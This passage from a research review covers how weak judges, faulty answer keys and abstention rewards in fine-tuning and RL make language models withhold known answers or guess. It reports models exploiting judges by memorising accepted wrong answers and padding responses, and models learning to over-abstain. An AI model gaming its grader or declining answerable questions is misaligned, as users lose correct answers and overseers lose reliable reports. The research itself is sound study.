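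PopQA's training questions in these runs were about well-known subjects, and Llama had known most of the former-state capitals. A weak judge can therefore suppress answers that are easy for the model, as long as the questions share a feature the model can recognize.

### Why a jury rejected the same answers

Combining several judges could help if they rejected different answers. Yue and Vance tested a majority vote of five judges, again set to accept 35% of the untrained model's answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers about former states. Qwen2.5 then withheld 85% of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama withheld 95%, about the same as with a single judge.

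The judges came from different companies and research groups but often rejected the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar mistakes, which suggests that adding stronger judges may not provide much independence either.

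The jury distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. Used less strictly, it could reject only two or four of the twelve right answers, instead of four to eight, while accepting no more wrong answers than a single judge at the 50% setting. Yue and Vance didn't train a model with this looser jury, so its effect on withholding is unknown.

### A loss that overall scores don't show

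A developer would normally monitor accuracy and how often the model abstains, but couldn't tell from either number that a model has stopped answering one type of question. At the strictest setting, models trained with judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often withheld 26.6. The judges had concentrated the withholding on the questions they doubted, without increasing the total.

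In the test with hand-set verdicts, Llama's average score on ordinary PopQA questions was only slightly lower when the lenient grader rejected the twelve answers (71.4) than when it accepted them (74.1). Someone who saw only those scores would not suspect that the models had stopped giving 90% of the former-state capitals in the first case and kept nearly all of them in the second.

Yue and Vance found a similar loss on questions of the form "In what country is X?" During training, the strict judges rejected 62% of the correct country answers that Llama gave in at least 31 of 32 samples. In a test on 2,569 new PopQA questions, Llama trained with these judges withheld 83% of the country answers it had been sure of before training, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

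On some other types of question, strict judges did less damage than random rejections. For example, after training with the judges, Llama withheld 56% of the occupations it had been sure of, compared with 95% after random rejections. That comparison is based on only 17 questions, but it fits the finding that judges move withholding from one subject to another.

Yue and Vance suggest checking for this problem before training by counting how often the judge rejects the model's most consistent answers to each type of question. For Llama, this count was a fair predictor of which types of question it would later withhold answers to under strict judges (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50). The correlation was only 0.14 at the more lenient setting, which a developer would be more likely to choose, so the check may fail there.

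### Wrong answers that the judge accepts

As described earlier, the models mostly memorized the wrong answers that their judges accepted, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This suggests that a weak judge does not pass on its mistaken beliefs in the same way as its doubts.

Yue and Vance confirmed that this was memorization. They trained models with a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, so its errors had no pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, because the models had learned which ones earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted 35–36% of their wrong answers, the rate expected by chance. Memorization also grew with the number of times a model saw the same question, whereas one pass through a larger set of questions was enough to teach it to withhold answers.

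Errors shared by several judges spread more. Yue and Vance measured a carry-over of 26% instead of 9% when they compared the judges with graders that made random errors, a comparison that leaves shared mistakes in the measurement. Much of the difference came from the form of the answers and the kind of question. A common misconception might spread even more, but they didn't test one separately.

False acceptances that follow a pattern can teach a model to guess even when they don't spread the judge's belief. On NQ-open, a dataset of search questions, models were more willing to answer new questions where their own judge would have accepted a wrong answer. They had learned which questions were worth attempting, but not the particular wrong answers. Yue and Vance tested directly whether rejections spread more because they were easier to predict, and found no clear difference. The evidence therefore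 doesn't support a general rule that false rejections always spread and false acceptances never do.

The table compares the two kinds of harm for Llama trained with Qwen3.5-9B as its judge. The first two result columns are per 100 new PopQA questions. The score is the average over all questions, with 100 points for a right answer, 50 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

| Judge's setting | Wrong answers | Known answers withheld | Score |
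|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 18 | 0.1 | 81.7 |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 6 | 12.0 | 81.0 |
| Accepts about 50% | 2 | 29.7 | 74.3 |
| Accepts about 35% | 0.4 | 41.4 | 69.0 |

Even the lenient judge taught the model few new falsehoods. The untrained Llama had scored 80.7, so the judge mainly left its existing guesses in place. Making the judge stricter removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also many right ones. In this setting, the weak labeler taught the model to withhold answers more than to make false statements. This fits only half of the prediction about labelers who know less than the model.

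Models can exploit false acceptances more severely in other kinds of training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) found that models fooled more accurate judges less, but had too few comparisons to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the capability gap between judge and model.

### When the answer key rejects right answers

An answer key can also cause withholding. On NQ-open, the key required answers to match short reference strings, and it rejected 37–39% of the answers that a second check counted as right. On the other two datasets, it rejected 4–13%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than the main judges, did the second check with access to the reference answers, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 93% of the items they could settle.

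Suppose that, with a perfect key, answering scores higher than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the key instead rejects 38% of right answers and all wrong ones, that threshold rises to about 81% (0.5/0.62). The faulty key therefore rewards the model for withholding many answers that are probably right.

After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new NQ-open questions, and its score fell from 61.1 to 59.8. Four of six Qwen2.5 runs abstained on every question. The key's false rejections affected all types of question, unlike the judges' doubts about former states, and the models learned to abstain much more generally.

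The four runs that always abstained had also lost some of their ability to answer. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", these models got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model, and nearly half of the forced attempts ended without an answer. If training goes far enough, a model can therefore lose some of its ability to answer as well as withhold answers it knows.

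### Using the model's own answers as the key

For the runs with no outside judge, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated the shared answer as correct, whether or not it was true. If fewer agreed, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The model learned to answer when its earlier samples had mostly agreed and to abstain otherwise.

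This worked about as well as the real answer key. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the average score was 0.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 points higher. None of the 18 runs produced a model that abstained on everything. Llama withheld 11% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen2.5 9%, far less than with the strict judges.

The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 scored 3.4 points lower with the vote than with the answer key because it was overconfident. The vote rewarded answers that 20 to 25 of its 32 samples agreed on, but those answers were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 matching samples brought the score back to the answer key's level.

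Choosing the right cutoff therefore requires some correct answers. Estimates of the cutoff from 100 labeled questions ranged from 15 to 31 matching samples, so a small set of labels might not help much. Setting the cutoff too high also makes models withhold answers they know. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama withheld 59% of the former-state capitals it had known and Qwen2.5 withheld 24%.

These results complicate the knowledge-gap argument because the labels came from the same model before training, not from a separate labeler with different facts. The model could still learn to guess if it had been overconfident, or to withhold answers if the cutoff was too strict. A knowledge gap can cause either problem, but so can a reward rule that sets the wrong cutoff for uncertain answers.

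A better-informed judge helps when it isn't forced to reject too many answers. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the models withheld none of the former-state capitals they had known, and their average score was 2.0 points higher than with their own votes. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge and the right answer shown to it, the advantage was 3.1 points. But when this judge could accept only 35% of answers, training again caused withholding. For Llama, the gap between former and present-day states was 22 percentage points larger than after random rejections, while Qwen2.5 showed no clear difference.

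### When the model can't abstain

False rejections have a different effect in mathematics, where models usually get no reward for abstaining. If the judge accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, right answers earn *a* − *b* more reward on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that when the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they multiply the training signal by this difference. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1, but right answers still earn more, so the model can learn to produce them.

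Xu and colleagues found that their rule-based checker falsely rejected about 20% of the model's attempts during RL. Early in training, it marked every attempt wrong on half of the problems, compared with 35% when language models did the grading. The model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts receive the same reward, so the false rejections caused a substantial loss of signal. The researchers added TinyV, a small language model that reviews rejected answers, which improved results by up to 10% on math tests and made learning faster.

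A judge that consistently rejects one kind of correct answer may not cause a lasting problem if the model can express the answer another way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a judge that rejected right answers containing a common formatting mark. The models learned to stop using the mark, then reached nearly the same accuracy as with a perfect judge. A model whose judge rejects "Rome" has no equivalent workaround. The judge would probably reject other correct wordings too, while "I don't know" reliably earns half a point.

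False acceptances did more harm than false rejections in those arithmetic tests. When the judge accepted answers that were close but wrong, accuracy stopped improving, and when it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed. But the pattern of errors also matters. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added random errors to rewards for grade-school math problems and found that false rejections reduced accuracy faster than false acceptances.

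### How far the closed-book results extend

The evidence for withholding comes from short factual answers and small models. Yue and Vance saw weaker effects of the same kind in three smaller models, but didn't test larger ones. They also looked for similar patterns in judges' verdicts on open-ended requests. The false rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so they didn't train a model on that task. A judge of long answers may still wrongly reject answers on certain subjects more often, but these experiments can't show whether a model would learn to avoid those subjects.

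Changing the reward instead of the judge's threshold partly avoids the problem. Yue and Vance left the judge at its lenient default and raised the reward for abstaining from 0.5 to 0.85. They also changed how the training method scaled rewards, since the usual scaling could cancel the increase. Llama then withheld only 1% of the former-state capitals with the Qwen3.5-9B judge, but it gave more wrong answers than a model trained with the answer key under the same reward. Qwen2.5 had a similar result, withholding 5% of the capitals and giving about twice as many wrong answers.

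The finding that models keep the facts they withhold also depends on a KL penalty used throughout the main experiments. The penalty lowers the reward when the trained model's output probabilities move too far from those of the untrained model. Without it, 22–94% of answers to new questions changed, compared with 8–17% with it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 74.9% to 38.6%, even though the models almost never abstained.

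## Whether reinforcement learning or better-matched data removes the problem

If a knowledge gap makes models guess, closing it should reduce guessing. Developers can change the demonstrations to match what the model knows, as Gekhman and colleagues did when they relabeled Unknown questions with "I don't know". They can also use reinforcement learning to score the model's own answers instead of writing answers for it to imitate, which Goldberg thought was the only real solution for factual questions. Both approaches have reduced false statements, but the trained models often also answer fewer of the questions they could have answered.

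### Testing the model before writing its training data

Meta matched some of Llama 3's training data to what the model knew. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the guiding principle that later training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
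3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the passage as a reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training answer.

Suppose the passage describes Ron Konopka's work in genetics. If Llama 3 calls him a film director in one answer, an actor in another and a journalist in a third, all three answers are informative and wrong, so a refusal goes into the training data. Nobody has to guess what information the model has stored. Llama 3 also judges the answers, but it has more information when judging because it is given the passage.

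The questions come from text that the model saw in pretraining, so some refusals probably concern facts it has stored but failed to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found many such facts in much stronger models. Training a model to refuse these questions could make it less likely to give the answers even when reasoning would have helped it recall them. Meta published no figures on how much the procedure reduced hallucination.

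### Keeping the answer and adding doubt

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used a quicker test, asking the model each training question once and comparing its answer with the key. They then trained it on all the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A demonstration about Konopka would still give the answer "geneticist", followed by "I am unsure".

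The training data therefore still includes every fact that was unfamiliar to the model. If the method works, marking demonstrations of those facts as uncertain can make them less harmful, without the need to remove them.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked questions that have no valid answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. On one such set, the pretrained LLaMA-13B refused 24% of the questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 6%, and R-Tuning raised it to 96%. But ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA-7B's refusal rate on the same set from 9% to 18%, so training only on definite answers doesn't always suppress refusals.

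The R-Tuning paper also ranked the models' answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On MMLU subjects used in training, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. R-Tuning made almost no difference on one set of factual questions (94.4 against 94.0), and it lowered LLaMA-7B's score on new types of factual question from 78.1 to 74.6.

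One version of R-Tuning found the uncertain questions without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure". This version scored higher than the original in eight of twelve comparisons. As with the models trained on their own majority votes, disagreement among a model's answers was a useful guide to what it knew. However, the main tests don't show how often R-Tuning made models doubt answers they knew.

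### Better demonstrations that produce a worse model

The knowledge-gap argument implies that more accurate demonstrations can produce a less accurate model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME*. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and fine-tuned separate copies on the two sets. They then used preference tuning on pairs of biographies.

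The table gives results for 183 other people. The last column is an average over biographies.

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base model, with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
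| Preference-tuned on its own biographies, favoring the more accurate | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| Preference-tuned to favor biographies written with documents | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The base model's biographies were about 16 points more accurate when it wrote them with documents than from memory, but the copy trained on the document-based biographies was about 2 points less accurate than the copy trained on the memory-based ones. That 2-point gap is small next to the 18-point gap that preference tuning produced. The document-based biographies weren't longer, at least for the people in the test set, so length doesn't explain why the model trained to prefer them wrote so many more claims.

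Lin and colleagues then applied the idea to Llama-2 70B, using 3,200 general instructions with answers written by people. When an instruction called for facts, they replaced the human answer with answers the base model had written. They kept the human answers for all other instructions.

Fine-tuning on matched data lowered the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, and the number of true claims from 21.1 to 19.9. The model followed general instructions about as well. The base model, prompted with a few examples, had made only 13.5 false claims per biography, so the matched data prevented roughly half of the increase that came with fine-tuning. On another set of factual requests, the share of true claims hardly changed.

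These models usually give an answer, so the main loss here was detail. After further training, the model wrote a short biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actor, while the standard model wrote a long one with many errors.

### Teaching the facts first

Instead of removing unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations, a developer can teach them to the model beforehand. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, did this with two low-rank adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier:

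1. Split the demonstrations into separate facts and write several paraphrases of each.
2. Train a "knowledge" adapter on these facts, then freeze it.
3. With that adapter attached, train a "skill" adapter on the demonstrations.
4. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the model with only the skill adapter.

In the third step, the demonstrations contain nothing new to the model, so they shouldn't teach it to guess. The facts can even be about invented people, because they are removed along with the first adapter. Liu and colleagues made several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same people. One might contain a person's birth year and another their birthplace, and the skill adapter had to learn to write only what the attached adapter contained.

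Researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, then trained it only on biographies of those people. When the model was asked for biographies of real people, about 45% of its claims were correct, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. When it was trained on the same invented biographies without being taught the facts first, only 15% were correct.

The difference between 45% and 15% is strong evidence for the knowledge-gap argument, because the demonstrations came from the same source and only the first stage was missing. But it doesn't establish that the worse model had learned to guess. In the short-question version of the experiment, the model fine-tuned without the first stage could answer 58% of the questions about invented people, compared with 4% for the skill adapter alone. It had stored many invented facts, which may have interfered with real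 ones, as Kaplan and colleagues found.

Another test supports the idea that the skill adapter had learned to use stored facts. Liu and colleagues made two new knowledge adapters, one in which the fictitious Mira Telka was an astrophysicist and one in which she was an architect. When the model was asked about fictitious people like her, its answers matched the facts in whichever adapter was attached about 95% of the time. This is close to Schulman's description of fine-tuning as teaching a procedure for reading answers off a graph of facts.

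The benefits were smaller on other tasks. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 74.4% on descriptions of medical topics, and from 46.4% to 47.9% on short factual questions. Liu and colleagues also tried simpler ways of matching the data. Training only on familiar subjects raised biography accuracy to 41.2% but lowered medical accuracy to 65.9%. Training on the model's own writing, as Lin and colleagues recommend, was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both biographies and medical descriptions.

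### The cost in withheld answers

The main risk of including "I don't know" in the training data is that the model says it too often. Liu and colleagues compared the usual method, which uses "I don't know" as the training answer to real questions the model can't answer, with a version that used invented facts and separate adapters.

| | Usual method | Facts taught first |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered correctly | 53.2% | 54.9% |
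| Known questions answered with "I don't know" | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| Unknown questions answered with "I don't know" | 85.3% | 85.6% |

Both models withheld about a third of the answers they knew. Using invented facts gave the researchers nearly complete control over what the second model had learned, so mistakes in sorting known from unknown facts are unlikely to be the main reason for the withheld answers. The model may struggle to apply the distinction to real questions.

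In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in right answers with a stricter definition of unknown. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if every sample was wrong. Averaged over four question sets, with no documents to consult, training on these answers cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's wrong answers from 61% to 11%, but also cut its right answers from 23% to 10%.

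The abstaining also spread beyond factual questions. A model trained this way declined 91% of a set of grade-school math problems, although it had solved 83% of them before the training. So even when relabeling marks exactly which training questions a model should decline, the model can still learn a poor rule for when to decline other questions.

### Is reinforcement learning required?

Goldberg argues that RL is required for questions about facts the model has stored, but he considers SFT very effective when the prompt supplies the text to work from. He also expects RL to discourage guessing over time, since invented answers usually score badly. He counts any training that scores the model's own answers as RL, whatever the algorithm.

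A reader commented that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, seemed to contradict this, because one of its figures shows the SFT model hallucinating less than both the base model and the models trained further with RL. Another reader replied that the figure combines models of different sizes, and that SFT did better than RL only for the largest, with 175 billion parameters, and by a small margin.

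A better reason to set this comparison aside is that the figure measures how much information models made up in tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from text in the prompt. Goldberg never claimed that those tasks need RL. The result is a fair objection to the general claim that SFT causes hallucination and RL reduces it, but it is a poor test of whether a model invents facts it hasn't stored.

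The word "required" still seems too strong, because Liu and colleagues reduced false claims with supervised training alone. But they had to control what the model knew, and Goldberg recommends RL because that is difficult to do.

### The same answers under two reward schemes

Wei and colleagues trained models with two versions of RL. In the first, a right answer earned 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", lost 1. In the second, abstaining earned 0 instead, so a guess was worthwhile only if it was more than 50% likely to be right.

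Both schemes compare each response's reward with its group's average. Suppose that one of eight attempts is "I don't know", three are right and four are wrong. Under the second scheme the average is −1/8, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is 3/8 and abstaining becomes less likely. Under the first scheme, abstaining and answering wrongly always get the same reward, so training can't favor one over the other.

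The table shows average results on the four sets of questions, in percent. Wei and colleagues used only one of the sets for training. The shares of "I don't know" are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
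| SFT with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 27.8 |
| RL, abstaining loses a point | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| RL, abstaining earns 0 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

RL that penalized abstaining made both models give more wrong answers than before. Changing only the reward for "I don't know" cut Llama's wrong answers by 43 points and its right answers by 6 points. The knowledge gap between the judge and the model was the same in both runs, so this result supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation based on scoring.

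The results of SFT on correct answers also fit the knowledge-gap argument, since the models stopped abstaining and became less accurate. However, the training also taught them to answer without reasoning. An SFT model solved only 16% of the math problems that the untrained model usually solved, which suggests that it had stopped working through them. Reasoning can help with recall too, so losing it may explain some of the factual errors.

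In the fourth row, the models learned from their own reasoning, which ended in a right answer where they had found one and in "I don't know" on unknown questions. This avoided most of the damage from ordinary SFT, but Llama still gave about as many wrong answers as it had before training. For that model, matched data prevented new guessing but did little to reduce existing guessing, as the rival view predicts.

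Wei and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving an extra reward for abstaining on questions where all 256 sampled answers had been wrong. In tests with documents supplied, this did not improve on the simpler reward. They suggest the list of unknown questions went out of date as the model changed during training. Ordinary RL avoids this because it keeps sampling new answers.

The reward scheme also reduced wrong answers in larger models, but by less. On one set of questions with documents, the share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5 32B.

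### Problems with no answer

Reinforcement learning can teach models to stop abstaining even when the answer key is correct. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics. Every problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only correct solutions earned a reward. After training, Llama 3.1 8B was given three sets of questions with no valid answer and declined to answer at most 1% of each set.

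They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded "I don't know" as the answer to those. Llama declined 75–79% of the unanswerable math problems. It also declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it was trained only on math. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined almost none of the math problems.

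Accuracy in mathematics usually fell only slightly, if at all. Llama's accuracy on one standard test fell from 43% to 40%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at 72% on that test, but fell from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. Some of this loss could come from faulty labels. Another model had created the unanswerable problems, and about 13% of a manually checked sample were unsuitable. If some of those still had solutions, training rewarded the model for declining problems it could have solved.

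These results support the argument about scoring, but they are weaker evidence about stored knowledge. A model that notices when a problem lacks a number may not notice that it never learned Konopka's occupation. The answerable test questions were also all mathematical, so a model could have started to withhold facts it knew without its score changing.

### Learning caution from mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training on mathematics could make a model better at judging its factual answers. They first stated a confidence threshold *t* in each problem and applied the matching penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. The threshold had little effect on the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which abstained too often even when *t* was 0 and a wrong guess carried no penalty.

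They had more success when the model stated its confidence *p* along with each answer. The reward was

R = 2pv − p²

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's real chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.27 on average, while claiming 30% earns 0.09.

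After this training, Wu and colleagues tested the model on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Its accuracy stayed at about 6%. But the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 50% if confidence were assigned at random. The average error in its confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

The model had received no factual training, so the improvement must come from making better use of information it already had. This supports the assumption that a model can partly detect gaps in its knowledge. The ability was still limited, because the model would have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly even if it had abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%. GPT-5, without this training, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time.

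### The judge still has to recognize a right answer

Reinforcement learning leaves a knowledge gap but moves it to grading. The model no longer copies unfamiliar answers from a labeler, but the judge must know whether an answer such as "geneticist" is correct when the model writes it.

Wei and colleagues got very different results when they replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based program, though both judges had access to the correct answers. On one set of questions with documents supplied, the model trained with the language-model judge gave 57% right and 19% wrong answers. The model trained with the program abstained on nearly every question, giving about 4% wrong answers and almost no right ones. The program probably rejected many right answers because of their wording, as the answer keys in the previous section did.

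Goldberg suggested using a language model to compare the trained model's answer with one written by a person. The judge has to recognize whether the two answers mean the same thing, but it doesn't need to know the fact itself. This closes most of the knowledge gap when a reliable answer is available. Without one, the developer needs a judge that relies on its own knowledge, and Yue and Vance found that such a judge can train the model to withhold whole categories of facts.

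Preference tuning can also increase false statements when the judge has as much knowledge as the model being trained. Lin and colleagues used their fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model to score its own responses for how well they followed instructions. Tuning on these scores raised the number of true claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6 and the number of false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. The judge and the trained model started with the same knowledge, so the likely cause is that long, detailed responses received higher scores.

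Scoring the model's own answers does not necessarily undo the effect of earlier demonstrations, either. Lin and colleagues preference-tuned two versions of a model, adding a second scorer that checked facts against retrieved documents. The first version had initially been trained on human answers to factual instructions, and the second on answers the base model had written. After preference tuning, the second version still had a higher share of true claims on all three sets of factual requests, by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points.

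### Which results favor which explanation

Several of these results would be expected under more than one explanation. The table compares the knowledge-gap argument with the rival view about pretraining and scoring and with the possibility that new facts only interfere with old ones.

| Result | Knowledge gap teaches guessing | Pretraining and scoring cause guessing | New facts displace old ones |
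|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate demonstrations produce a less accurate model | Expected | Not expected | Expected if the model stores the new facts |
| The same demonstrations do less harm if the model learns the facts first | Expected | Not expected | Expected if those facts are kept separate |
| A better reward for abstaining reduces wrong answers | Possible | Expected | Not expected |
| Math training improves confidence in factual answers | Possible | Possible | Not expected |

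A success for RL therefore doesn't by itself support the knowledge-gap argument, even though Goldberg recommended RL because of that argument. A more useful experiment would fine-tune two copies of a model on equal numbers of answers and refusals, using answers familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other. Both would then go through the same RL, with a reward for abstaining and a judge that reliably recognized right answers. If the copy trained on unfamiliar answers still guessed more on new questions, those demonstrations would have had a lasting effect. If the copies abstained equally often and equally well, developers who finish with this kind of RL would have less reason to match their demonstrations to the model.
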